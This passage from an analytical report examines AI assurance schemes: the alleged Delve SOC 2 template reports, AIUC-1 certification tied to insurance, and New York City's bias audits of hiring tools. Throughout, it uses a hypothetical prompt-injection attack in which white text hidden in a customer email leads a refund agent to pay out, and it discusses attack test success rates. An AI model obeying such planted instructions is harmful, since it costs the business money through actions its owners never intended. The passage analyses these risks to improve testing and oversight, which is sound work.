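No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations. In a notice on its page *System and Organization Controls*, the AICPA says that it is looking into them. It promises to act against members who didn't follow professional standards or weren't enrolled in peer review, and it can refer unlicensed firms to the state boards. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, has parted ways with it, according to an Economic Times report reposted by Infinity Compliance. This is weak evidence of whether the allegations are true, because investors tend to avoid bad publicity whether or not it is fair.

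| Point | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| The leaked spreadsheet was Delve's | Delve agrees |
| Hundreds of the leaked reports share a template | DeepDelver published the files; Delve says overlap is normal |
| Delve supplied pre-written board minutes | Delve agrees, and calls them templates |
| Drafts contained test results before customers had described their systems | Alleged from the leaked drafts; Delve says auditors test the controls before issuing the final reports |
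| Accounting firms signed without testing | Alleged; Delve denies it |
| An attacker stole the data to smear Delve | Alleged by Delve; DeepDelver describes the authors as dissatisfied customers |

Delve's theory about the attacker bears on the accuser's motives but does little to rebut the evidence. A stolen document can be genuine, and Kaushik identifies the spreadsheet as Delve's own. DeepDelver also admits some things that a smear campaign might have left out, such as that the writer's company kept quiet when Delve's software gave a customer false answers about its security.

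The defence that the drafts were only drafts is stronger, since an auditor could have replaced the text after doing real tests. DeepDelver says this didn't happen, and that final reports differed from the drafts only in having a digital signature. The post gives examples from a handful of companies, so a wider comparison of drafts with final reports would be valuable.

If the auditors wrote the templates, as Delve says, much of the blame may shift from the platform to them. That would make no difference to the kitchen shop, because a test result written before the test is worthless whoever wrote it. The auditors' working papers should show whether they tested anything. Peer reviewers can inspect those papers, but the shop's owner can't.

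### Why buyers didn't notice

A customer can see immediately whether a vendor has a SOC 2 report, but judging the report takes time and some expertise, and many customers don't try. DeepDelver says that quite a few large companies never opened the report and just ticked a box. Others asked to see the penetration test or the latest risk assessment, and DeepDelver's company lost several deals because it had nothing honest to send them.

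Vendors shopping for a report face Akerlof's lemons problem, because they can compare platforms on price and speed but not on how carefully the accountants work. DeepDelver reports that a director of one certification firm offered to arrange both a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate for less than $2,000. At $150 an hour, that would buy about 13 hours of work for two audits, so a careful accountant can't match the price.

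The most striking evidence in the case was the repetition across reports, which no single buyer could see. Each customer received one report, and a template is hard to recognize without a second copy to compare. SOC 2 reports go only to selected readers, so outsiders rarely have two. Until the leak, the people best placed to notice the repetition worked at Delve and the accounting firms, and they had little reason to complain about it.

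Trust pages make it even easier to skip the report. The accountant Oliver notes in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that DeepDelver examined 322 trust pages Delve hosted for its customers, and 321 listed the same SOC 2 controls. The shop's owner would see a tidy list of security measures and probably wouldn't think to compare it with another company's.

If a SOC 2 report turns out to be worthless, the companies that relied on it may face legal consequences, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). The audited company also loses credibility, even when it was the auditor who breached independence. That gives honest vendors a reason to choose a careful accountant, although the reason is weak if their customers never read the report.

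### Was this one rogue company?

Delve's competitors could fairly object to the whole industry being judged by one company's alleged conduct. The best public data comes from one of those competitors, Secureframe, a compliance platform where Rubbinaccio works. In March 2026, Secureframe collected the AICPA's public peer-review records and identified 261 firms that do SOC 2 work.

| Peer-review status | Firms | Share |
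|---|---|---|
| Passed, and made the result public | 193 | 73.9% |
| Reviewed, but result hidden | 31 | 11.9% |
| Last review more than three years old | 17 | 6.5% |
| Never reviewed | 9 | 3.4% |
| Passed with deficiencies | 7 | 2.7% |
| Failed | 4 | 1.5% |

These results appear to support the objection. Of the 204 firms with a recent public rating, 5.4% failed or had deficiencies, compared with 15.4% of all accounting firms with public ratings. Some of the 17 older reviews were still within the permitted interval, and some of the nine firms without a review may have been too new to need one.

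However, the sample probably makes the industry look better than it is. Rubbinaccio found the firms through auditor directories and by searching published peer-review documents for mentions of SOC work. A firm that publishes nothing and avoids directories would be hard to find this way, and a firm that signs whatever a platform sends it might well prefer not to be found.

Peer review was also poorly designed to catch the conduct alleged at Delve. A reviewer who opened a single SOC 2 file could find it complete and never learn that hundreds of others were identical. In the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the AICPA acknowledges that one file is often not enough. In May 2026 it told reviewers who see warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, to compare several files, often about five. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests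 now count against the firm. AICPA staff also planned to start contacting the leaders of upcoming reviews of SOC 2 firms early, beginning in June.

Comparing five files is a big improvement. If half of a firm's reports came from one template, five reports chosen at random would include at least two from that template about 81% of the time. But the method works only if the reviewer already suspects something, and a firm may have to wait three years for its next review.

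Concern about copied reports also predates the Delve allegations. In February 2026 a director at the audit firm Schellman told the Journal of Accountancy that with some firms "you can compare any five of their reports" and find only the client's logo different. Schellman sells more expensive examinations, so it has an interest in making this criticism. But the AICPA had warned in its earlier alert that some platforms' websites listed auditors who didn't appear to be licensed CPA firms. An AICPA vice-president has since said that some firms rely too heavily on platforms and apply too little of their own judgement.

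Stricter public oversight might not have prevented this either. Oliver compares the case with BF Borgers, an accounting firm that the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged over audit work behind more than 1,500 company filings. The national audit inspector had found deficiencies in 29 of the 30 BF Borgers audits it examined, yet the firm faced few consequences for years. Oliver finds it less clear who is responsible for checking SOC 2 reports on private companies.

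The evidence therefore suggests that the incentives and weak checks extend well beyond Delve, but it doesn't show how many accountants gave in to the incentives. Comparing a random sample of final SOC 2 reports with each other and with their working papers would give a much better answer, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Stopping the audited company or its platform from choosing and paying the accountant would address the incentives more directly, and researchers have tried this with pollution audits.

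### What a sound report shows about an agent

Now suppose the shop's vendor hired an accountant who did everything properly. One of the vendor's controls requires a second employee to approve every software change. The vendor made 300 changes during the period, including a dozen to the agent's instructions. The accountant picks 25 of the 300 and finds an approval for each.

This is useful evidence that the vendor runs an orderly business, but if six of the 300 changes had no approval, the sample of 25 would still have a 59% chance of missing all six. More importantly, an approval shows that a colleague agreed to the new instructions, but not whether those instructions made the agent more likely to obey white text in a customer's email.

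Most security controls are meant to keep unauthorised people out of a system, but someone who uses prompt injection, for example by hiding instructions in a complaint, never has to log in. The agent uses its own valid account to issue a refund it has permission to issue, and the log records the payment correctly. Every control in the report could work as described while the shop loses money. Processing integrity, which concerns whether a system does what it should, is more relevant, but it is an optional category, and DeepDelver found only security controls in the leaked reports.

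A Type II report also describes a period that has already ended. Chio, who runs a company that sells vendor checks, makes this point about vendors in general in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026). A report covering an agent can go out of date as quickly as a behavioural test, because the vendor may switch models after the period ends.

The shop should still ask for the report, since the vendor will hold thousands of its customers' emails. A sound report can show whether the vendor limits which employees may read them and removes access when someone leaves.

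### The October 2026 draft

The AICPA has proposed new SOC 2 criteria that mention AI directly. The draft adds points of focus on prompt manipulation, model monitoring, data poisoning (planting bad material in the data a model learns from), training data and automated decisions, according to Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*. The AICPA is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, but accountants may adopt them earlier.

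These additions would make it harder for a vendor to avoid discussing its agent. But points of focus are guidance on how to meet a criterion, and a company doesn't have to satisfy all of them. A vendor might respond to the point on prompt manipulation by adopting a rule to test its agent every year. The accountant would then check that the test took place and that someone dealt with the findings. How much the shop learned would still depend on how good the test was.

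The draft does not by itself address the conduct alleged at Delve, since an accountant can sign without testing under any criteria. Most buyers probably won't see reports under the new criteria until well into 2028. Until then, an owner who wants to know about white text should ask the vendor for its latest red-team results as well as its SOC 2 report. The AICPA's certification project with AIUC suggests that it, too, thinks agents need more than a SOC 2 report.

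## AIUC-1: a certificate tied to insurance

If the shop asks its vendor about white text, the vendor may offer an AIUC-1 certificate. To earn one, a company has to let outsiders attack its agent and read its records. The certificate can also lead to insurance for the agent. The company behind the standard argues that this insurance gives it a reason to be strict.

### A standard from an insurance start-up

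The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). By September 2026 it had raised $40 million, according to *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026). Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to work on products at Anthropic, and his co-founder Rajiv Dattani was an insurance partner at the consulting firm McKinsey.

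AIUC's model comes from fire insurance. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist credit Benjamin Franklin with solving Philadelphia's fire problem through insurance that rewarded safer building. The founders tell the story at more length in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Franklin's company paid when a house burned down, so it set rules, such as how far apart houses had to be, and sent inspectors to check. Around 1900, when electrical faults were starting fires, insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories, whose UL mark still appears on light bulbs. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, had invested in AIUC, but he pressed the founders on conflicts of interest.

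AIUC also wants to use attack tests to set premiums, because insurers have few records of losses caused by agents. Suppose an agent obeys 2% of the hostile emails in its tests. An insurer that expects 500 such emails a year, and an average loss of $400 for each one the agent obeys, would expect annual claims of 500 × 0.02 × $400 = $4,000. Only the 2% comes from the tests, so the insurer has to estimate the other two figures. Dattani says insurers already know how to estimate the cost of a data leak or a court case, but the number of attacks is harder to guess.

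### What the standard covers

AIUC-1 has six domains. The middle column below follows Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026), and the questions apply each domain to a refund agent.

| Domain | Examples of what it covers | A question about a refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Access controls, protection against leaks | Can one customer see another's order? |
| Security | Attack tests, safeguards against prompt injection | Does the agent obey white text? |
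| Safety | Outside testing, human review of harmful replies | Does anyone read the replies that a filter flags? |
| Reliability | Tests for invented facts and unauthorised tool calls | Does the agent make up a refund policy? |
| Accountability | Approval processes, plans for failures, checks on suppliers | Who switches the agent off when refunds go wrong? |
| Society | Guardrails against cyberattacks and other serious misuse | Could a stranger use the agent to write malware? |

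The security executive Lenny Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultancy's sales listing, gives 51 requirements with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, so Zeltser probably counted the requirements. The requirements also change every quarter. In January 2026 AIUC revised dozens of them and added a set for voice agents, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026). Mindgard sells attack testing for AI systems and would benefit if more companies sought the certificate.

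Some controls require no testing. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a company may "implement or document" its guardrails against misuse under the society domain. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety controls too. Kvist describes much of the standard as disclosure, which leaves each buyer to decide whether the result is good enough, since a hospital and a retailer can tolerate different risks. A buyer therefore needs the report behind the certificate, but a small business may not know how to interpret it.

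### From scope to certificate

Schellman, the first firm to audit against AIUC-1, describes a process that takes most companies four to eight weeks. With details from Zeltser and the founders, it looks like this:

1. The vendor decides which agent to submit.
2. AIUC compares the vendor's policies, technical documents and safeguards with the standard and lists the gaps.
3. AIUC helps the vendor fill the gaps, both on paper and in the software.
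4. AIUC attacks the agent with prompt injections, attempts to extract data and requests designed to trigger unsafe tool calls.
5. An accredited auditor, chosen by the vendor, examines the evidence and decides whether the vendor meets the standard.
6. AIUC issues a certificate that lasts for a year.
7. AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every quarter, and the vendor needs a new audit to renew.

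Mindgard says instead that the auditor runs the attack tests. The auditors' own descriptions are better evidence, and they match the list above. BSI, the British standards company, offers only the "Operational Controls Audit", which covers governance, policies and processes. The auditor still checks more than policies. Sensiba says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, which could reveal an unused administrator key.

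Schellman stresses that it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant. AIUC does both, helping with the repairs in step 3 and then testing them in step 4. This is convenient for a small vendor and seems to produce real improvements. Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that the first round of attacks sometimes succeeds up to 25% of the time and repairs often cut the failure rate by 90%.

Such a cut would reduce a 25% failure rate to 2.5%. This is a big improvement, but if each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 hostile emails would still have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The vendor's refund caps would then matter more than its filter. The failure rate may also be higher for new attacks. Labenz cited research in which human attackers defeated every defence they faced, including those that stopped a fixed list of attacks. Kvist replied that AIUC updates its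 tests each quarter, and that deciding when to stop testing is a judgement about cost and confidence, guided by what customers will pay for.

Mindgard found no published rule on how long a vendor has to fix a certified agent that fails a quarterly test, or on whether the vendor keeps its certificate in the meantime.

### Who approves the auditors

AIUC accredits the auditors itself, according to Zeltser. The auditors' marketing can suggest otherwise, because several of them hold accreditations from outside bodies for a different standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman is accredited by ANAB, an American accreditation body, to certify companies to that standard, and BSI lists three accreditations for it. Coalfire's press release is clearer that its provisional accreditation is for AIUC's own certification programme (Coalfire, 2026). Sensiba also started with provisional accreditation and announced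 full accreditation in November (Sensiba, 2026).

An accreditation body can withdraw an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier's accreditation if it finds the certifier's audits careless. AIUC-1 auditors answer to AIUC, which needs enough of them to handle its customers and has no comparable body overseeing it.

The partnership with the AICPA could add some outside oversight. The joint product, announced in October 2026, combines a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell reported that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Only a licensed accounting firm may sign the SOC 2 part, so peer reviewers could inspect that work. But they would be checking the accountant's work and not the attack tests, which are AIUC's. AIUC's main conflict of interest remains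 unless the partnership also gives someone else control of those tests or of the certificates.

### What certified companies disclose

In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents, announced the first insurance policy backed by an AIUC-1 certificate (ElevenLabs, 2026). ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, "confirming their robustness". It doesn't report the number of failed tests, the policy's limit or its exclusions.

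Fieldguide, which makes agents for accounting firms, also emphasises the amount of testing, citing thousands of attack scenarios and tests at least every quarter (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026, *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification*). Other companies emphasise being first. KPMG presented itself as the first Big Four accounting firm with a certified AI capability, and in November the accounting-software company BlackLine called itself the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

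The number of tests is little evidence of an agent's security without the number of failures. ElevenLabs' total averages about 417 tests per category. If its agents had passed all 417 tests in one category, the true failure rate for similar attacks would probably be below 0.7%. If they had failed ten, the best estimate would be 2.4%, and the company could still have published the same total. According to Mindgard, the advertised figure of more than 5,000 scenarios also includes many variations on the same techniques, so the attacks are less varied than the total suggests. A much smaller set of tests could therefore be just as demanding if it fitted the product better.

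The standard is public, as the Cloud Security Alliance notes, but the detailed results go into a report that vendors share with prospective customers. A large bank can ask for that report and have its security staff read it, but outside researchers can't compare results across vendors the way they compared ClawHub's scanners.

### Too many jobs for one company

Zeltser thinks the most serious problem is how many roles AIUC has. It writes the standard, runs the attack tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. According to Zeltser, the security researcher Zack Korman has argued that this creates conflicts of interest at every step.

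A stricter standard would fail more applicants and bring in less money from fees. Staff who have spent weeks helping a vendor repair its agent would find it awkward to fail the agent afterwards. AIUC would also lose a possible insurance customer with each refusal.

The vendor picks the auditor, so auditors have the usual reason to be lenient with a client they want to keep. The vendor also decides what AIUC tests, because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The shop's vendor could submit the part of its product that answers questions about orders and leave out the part that issues refunds. Its certificate would be accurate, but nobody would have tested the refund tool with the white text.

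Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and many ratings turned out to be too high. The comparison is fair for the fees, but a company that disliked its credit rating could try another agency, whereas a vendor can't choose a more lenient tester because AIUC runs all the attack tests. This removes one source of pressure to be lenient, though concentrating the work in one company creates other pressures. The advantage may not last, since Mindgard expects competing standards for agents, perhaps from NIST or ISO.

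### Does AIUC lose money when a certified agent fails?

Kvist answers the comparison by saying that a rating agency such as Moody's risked only its reputation, while AIUC will have "skin in the game" through its insurance. If certified agents cause large losses, AIUC suffers too.

Insurers pay the claims, not AIUC. Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that AIUC would become a managing general agent, a firm that designs, prices and sells policies on behalf of insurers. The insurers would pay AIUC an amount that depends on their profit. TBPN Digest (2026) also describes AIUC as relying on existing insurers' balance sheets. Mindgard, drawing on media reports, names Beazley as one of these insurers and says AIUC earns commission on premiums, perhaps with an extra commission when claims are low.

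None of these accounts gives the percentages or the exact formula, and the strength of AIUC's reply depends heavily on both. An invented book of 100 policies, each with a premium of $50,000, shows why. The premiums total $5 million a year. AIUC might have any of these contracts:

- **Flat commission:** AIUC receives 20% of premiums.
- **Profit-linked commission:** AIUC receives 40% of whatever remains of the premiums after claims and $1 million of the insurer's costs, or nothing if nothing remains.
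- **Share of losses:** AIUC receives 20% of premiums and pays 20% of claims.

| Claims in the year | AIUC's income, flat commission | AIUC's income, profit-linked commission | AIUC's income, share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | $0.8 million |
| $3 million | $1.0 million | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
| $5 million | $1.0 million | $0 | $0 |
| $10 million | $1.0 million | $0 | −$1.0 million |
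| $20 million | $1.0 million | $0 | −$3.0 million |

With a flat commission, AIUC earns the same amount however large the claims are. The profit-linked commission, which is closest to Dattani's description, gives AIUC a strong reason to prevent ordinary claims, because each extra $1 million of claims costs it $400,000, twice as much as under the share of losses. But the commission falls to zero once claims reach $4 million, so a $20 million disaster costs AIUC no more that year than $4 million of small claims. Only a share of losses would make AIUC pay part of the disaster's cost. Kvist accepts that nobody yet knows how often very large losses from AI will happen.

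The certification fee weakens the incentive further. Consider a weak applicant who would pay $60,000 for certification and $50,000 for insurance, and who has a 2% chance of a $5 million claim during the year. Its expected claims are $100,000, or twice its premium, so an insurer that knew this would refuse to cover it at that price. If the other policies produce $3 million of claims, accepting this applicant changes AIUC's expected income, before its own costs, by:

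- $60,000 + $10,000 = $70,000 with the flat commission
- 0.98 × $80,000 − 0.02 × $340,000 = $71,600 with the profit-linked commission
- $60,000 + $10,000 − $20,000 = $50,000 with the share of losses

In the second case, AIUC usually gains the fee plus 40% of the new premium. If the claim happens, it keeps the fee but loses its whole $400,000 commission on the other policies. AIUC gains on average under all three contracts, even though the insurer loses money. Refusing the applicant would be better for AIUC only if it had to pay more than 70% of claims.

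Kvist's second argument is stronger than the one about commission. He says that after large losses, insurers would stop working with AIUC and it would go out of business. Suppose its future business is worth $20 million and a $5 million claim would have a 20% chance of driving its insurers away. The weak applicant, with a 2% chance of such a claim, then costs AIUC an expected 2% × 20% × $20 million = $80,000, which is more than AIUC gains by accepting it.

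This only works if insurers can tell careless certification from bad luck. They have little loss data of their own, so they depend on AIUC's test results, even though they carry the losses while AIUC earns fees and commission. An insurer could reduce that dependence by hiring its own testers to repeat some of AIUC's attacks. Beazley or another large insurer could afford this and would have a much better reason to do it than a vendor would.

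Insurance also doesn't discipline AIUC when a certified company doesn't buy it. Mindgard describes certification and insurance as separate products, and when a client buys only the certificate, AIUC risks little beyond its reputation. Kvist criticised Moody's for being in the same position. Compulsory insurance, which AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes for AI developers, would close this gap. The history of Underwriters Laboratories doesn't quite support AIUC's case either. As Kvist tells it, insurers funded the laboratory, whereas AIUC's certification fees come from the companies it certifies.

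### What a ten-person firm would get

AIUC has no list price, according to Mindgard, which considers the certificate realistic mainly for large businesses. Kvist called Labenz's suggested range of five to six figures broadly correct. Clients pay yearly, and the price rises with the size and risk of the product.

Being small doesn't rule a firm out. Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that AIUC's smallest client had two or three employees when they started working together. AIUC had to help it set up the required security measures and fix the faults found in testing. AIUC's largest client, with thousands of employees, needed only a few hours from its engineers or security team. So the smallest firms may have the most work to do, although they also learn the most from it.

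A tiny company that sells agents to banks could recover the fee with one contract. The kitchen shop uses its agent only in its own business, so it can't recover the fee that way. Dattani, citing a study by the accounting firm EY, said that smaller companies' losses from AI were in the thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A fee of at least $10,000 a year is hard to justify against those losses, even if certification prevented all of them.

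The shop is more likely to come across AIUC-1 through a platform that already has the certificate. If the owner uses ElevenLabs to build a voice agent that answers customers' calls and issues refunds, ElevenLabs' certificate doesn't extend to her agent. ElevenLabs says agents built on its platform are "up to 75% of the way" to certification, and that customers can get their own certificates within weeks. One customer did so in four weeks for a voice agent that answers questions about property.

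The 75% is ElevenLabs' estimate of its progress towards a certificate, not the share of risk that the platform has removed. The platform supplies safeguards such as real-time moderation, but the shop's owner decides how much the agent may refund and which keys it holds. If she gives it her administrator key, most of the risk could lie in the remaining 25%. According to Kvist, AIUC has been experimenting with certificates that cover an agent as a particular customer uses it, under that customer's own policies. Such a certificate would answer the owner's question much better, but Kvist's example was a bank rather than a small shop.

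The shop's owner can still use a vendor's certificate if she asks what it covers. Zeltser advises buyers to identify the agent, tools, model versions and data flows that the audit examined, and to request evidence from the latest quarterly retest. She should also ask whether the tests put hostile instructions in customer messages while the refund tool was connected, how many of those attacks worked, and whether the vendor has changed its model since the last retest.

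## Audits under public law: New York City and Connecticut

The kitchen shop's owner can ignore AIUC-1, and a vendor without a SOC 2 report may lose customers but breaks no law. But since July 2023, New York City has required employers who rely on certain AI hiring software to obtain an outside audit every year. Connecticut will soon approve private organisations to check AI models, but it won't require anyone to use these organisations.

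### What the law asks of the shop

The law rarely requires an outside audit of an ordinary customer-service agent. The EU's AI Act could apply to a shop's agent if the shop sells to customers in the EU, but the Act's heaviest duties are for uses it classes as high-risk, which include ranking job applicants and scoring people's credit but not answering emails about damaged goods.

The shop may still have some lighter duties. Since 2 August 2026 the Act has required an AI system's provider, usually the company that supplied it, to ensure that people know when they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. A shop that builds its own agent and runs it under its own name could count as the provider, and would probably comply by adding a disclosure line to each email. Since February 2025 the Act has also required firms to make sure that staff who use AI understand it well enough. The European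 Commission proposed softening that duty in November 2025.

Even for high-risk uses, the provider usually assesses its own system instead of using an outside auditor. The deployer follows the instructions, assigns someone to oversee the system and keeps its logs for at least six months. The high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay, and in 2026 both the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses such as hiring.

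Connecticut passed a broad AI law, SB 5, in spring 2026, which also requires little of a refund agent. Its rules on AI companions exclude chatbots that a firm uses only for purposes such as customer service and doesn't market as companions, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026). If the shop used AI to choose among job applicants, it would have to notify them. It would not need a bias audit, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes, but a court hearing a discrimination claim could consider whether anyone had tested the tool for bias.

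In New York City, the same hiring tool could require an audit every year, even in a ten-person shop.

### How a New York bias audit works

New York City's Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scores CVs. An employer that uses one must have it tested for bias by an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in advance. The city revised its proposed detailed rules after each of two public hearings before enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to CIO Dive.

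The audit centres on one calculation. For each group of applicants, the auditor works out the selection rate, which is the share that the tool passes to the next stage. The impact ratio is that group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined. Suppose a tool screens 400 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
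|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 94 | 47% | 1.00 |
| Women | 200 | 70 | 35% | 0.74 |
| White | 200 | 90 | 45% | 1.00 |
| Black | 200 | 74 | 37% | 0.82 |
| White men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.80 |
| Black men | 100 | 44 | 44% | 0.88 |
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.60 |

The combined groups matter because an employer that looked only at race would see a ratio of 0.82 and miss the 0.60 for Black women. If the tool gives scores instead of passing or rejecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

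Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. Employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but under this law an employer may publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

The ratio is also unreliable for small employers. If a tool gives men and women the same 40% chance of passing and assesses 20 of each, the lower pass rate will be less than 0.8 times the higher one about 55% of the time, just by chance. With 2,000 of each, this would almost never happen. The city's rules partly address this by letting an employer rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool, if the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. But the pooled result describes the tool's average behaviour across those users, which may differ from how it treats one small employer's applicants.

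*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, calls the audit a "disparate impact audit" because it measures only one type of bias against a narrow set of groups. The calculation leaves out age and disability, for example.

### Who audits and who pays

New York City doesn't license auditors. Its rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of objective and impartial judgement, and exclude anyone who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. The auditor also can't be an employee of the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a substantial financial interest in either. The rules allow an ordinary audit fee, so the employer or the vendor can choose and pay the auditor, as in the other arrangements where the auditee pays.

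A vendor that sells one tool to 300 employers may well commission a single audit and give it to all of them. This is much cheaper for a small employer, but the auditor then depends on a client whose sales would suffer from a bad result.

A few firms appear to do much of the auditing. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics*, citing academic research on the published reports, attributes about 20% each to Holistic AI and DCI Consulting and about 16% to BABL AI. These figures cover only the audits that employers chose to publish. Established auditors have reputations to protect, which may encourage them to do good work.

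The required calculation limits how much a lenient auditor can help a client. Two auditors given the data in the table should both report 0.60 for Black women. The choice of data leaves more room for discretion, and the auditor often has to use what the client supplies.

### How employers decide whether the law applies

An employer first has to decide whether the law covers its software. The law applies only to a tool that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement, which the city's rules define narrowly. A tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

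Suppose a manager ranks 50 applicants by software score and interviews the top ten. If she looks only at the scores, the law covers the tool. If she also reads every CV and gives her own impression more weight, it probably doesn't. Nobody outside the firm can easily tell which she did, and she may not be sure herself, since people who have seen a score tend to be influenced by it.

*New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, an article by the law firm Fisher Phillips, explains that an employer can properly say it isn't covered as long as human managers play the predominant role in the decision. It also describes state bills that would remove this exemption and let applicants sue both employers and the companies that developed or sold the tools.

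Keeping a person in charge could help applicants. But the exemption depends on how the employer describes its own process, and a favourable description saves the employer the cost of an audit.

### What employers published

Very few employers published an audit. In September 2023, two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black (*NYC AI Audit Law*) could find results from only five companies, even with tips from lawyers and auditors.

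In *Null Compliance*'s larger search, 155 student investigators examined the websites of 391 employers much as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports (4.6% of employers) and 13 notices telling applicants about the tool (3.3%).

These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. Some probably used no such software, and others had decided that their software wasn't covered. When an employer publishes nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law, which is the problem the study's title refers to. The students may also have missed some audits, although an audit that is so hard to find isn't much use to an applicant.

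Nearly all the audits they did find reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results could also have stopped using the tool, changed how managers used it so that the law no longer applied, or simply not published the audit. As with ElevenLabs' count of 5,835 tests, the public sees only what the company chose to disclose.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed fewer than 20 experts and practitioners about the same system for *Auditing Work* (2024), so their findings explain what went wrong better than how often it happened. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. They also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and people using that title sold quite different services. The researchers attribute part of the law's weakness to industry lobbying, which narrowed the definition of a covered tool until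 most companies considered theirs exempt.

### What the state's auditors found

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed its enforcement during the period from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller's December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it reviewed compliance, as summarised in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

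The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 instances of possible non-compliance. If all 17 were real violations and included the department's one finding, the department's recall was about 6%. The state's auditors could be wrong about some of the 17, because they also had to judge from outside whether a tool was covered. But even if only half were real violations, the department would have missed most of them.

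The department relied heavily on complaints and received only two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post. State auditors made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, and most didn't reach the right place. Better call handling would help, but the main problem is that applicants often don't know an AI tool has screened them, as the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), explains. The department had particular trouble spotting violations when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit. An employer that ignored the whole law was therefore less likely to attract attention than one that posted a defective audit.

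Small fines are only part of the explanation. The fines are $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), but each day of unlawful use counts separately. If an audit costs $10,000 and an employer uses an unaudited tool for 60 days, the fines could reach $500 + 59 × $1,500 = $89,000. An employer interested only in money would then buy the audit if it saw at least about an 11% chance of having to pay those fines. Few employers would have put the chance that high, given only two complaints in two years in a city the size of New York.

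The department has promised more active enforcement. Several firms that predict a crackdown, including law firms and sellers of compliance services, would gain clients from one. The number of fines in 2026 and 2027 will therefore be better evidence of enforcement than their forecasts.

### From bias to security

These are bias audits, and some of their lessons don't apply to security. A bias audit measures how a tool treated past applicants, whose sex doesn't change in response to the audit, while a security review looks for weaknesses that attackers will try to exploit. If a city required reviewers to test every refund agent with the same 500 hostile emails, the results would be comparable, but vendors would train their agents on those emails and attackers would write new ones.

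The audits also measure outcomes and mostly don't cover how the employer runs the tool, so a similar security audit would miss the shop's unused administrator key. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such audits from assurance, which also examines the process behind the outcomes and continues while the system is in use.

The problem of coverage applies much more directly to agent security. A security law that covered agents with "substantial autonomy" would let a shop argue that its owner makes the real decisions because she glances at each refund. Whether the agent can move money would be harder to dispute. A regulator could also require every firm above a certain size to file a short statement, even if it uses no covered agent. Failing to file would then be a violation, and a false statement would leave written evidence. Even a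 short form would burden a ten-person shop, so this requirement makes more sense for vendors.

The main strength of New York's law is that employers had to post their audits, so outsiders could compare them. By contrast, nobody noticed the repetition in Delve's reports until a leak. A security report needs more care because a full list of an agent's weaknesses would help attackers. After fixing the weaknesses, a vendor could publish the number of attacks tried, the share that worked and the date of the retest.

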